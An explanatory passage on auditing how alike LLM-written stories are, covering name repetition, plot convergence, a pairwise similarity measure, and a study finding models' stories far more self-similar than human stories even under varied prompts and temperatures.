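Counting words takes little effort, but it can miss a plot that recurs under different names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a method removed up to 95% of the excess repetition of names across 20 models, but the plots of stories written without a prompt still converged. Auditors can also compare the parts of stories separately. For *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), experts split several continuations by the same Chinese model into setting, character and plot, and software measured the similarity of each part. The plots were highly similar for every model tested.

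The simplest summary is the average similarity over all pairs of stories:

sameness = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ sim(*i*, *j*)

Here *n* is the number of stories, and the sum runs over each pair once. The result is hard to interpret on its own, because stories written to the same prompt should have something in common.

Thennal D K and Hatzel compare how similar models' stories are to each other with how similar people's are. For each of 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, they collected two human stories and two from each of ten models. A rater sees one story and decides which of two others is closer to it in theme, events and outcome. Self-similarity is how often the rater picks the story from the same source over one from a different source, with all humans counted as one source. Self-similarity would be 50% if all stories were equally alike.

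The figure was mostly between 80% and 90% for the larger models. For people it was 30.8%, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. The researchers suggest that leading models write something like an average of the human stories, which resembles each human story more than those stories resemble one another. Software made these comparisons, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on a sample of 100. The annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

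Changing the prompt or the temperature did little to make the stories more varied. Even when the models were shown all the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, their stories resembled one another more than they resembled human stories. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made a clear difference for only one of the three models tested, a version of OLMo that had not yet been trained on preferences.

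To measure sameness, an auditor needs at least two stories from each model for every prompt, and two by different people to compare them with. One response per prompt was enough for IssueBench to measure stance, but it doesn't provide two stories by the same model from the same prompt.
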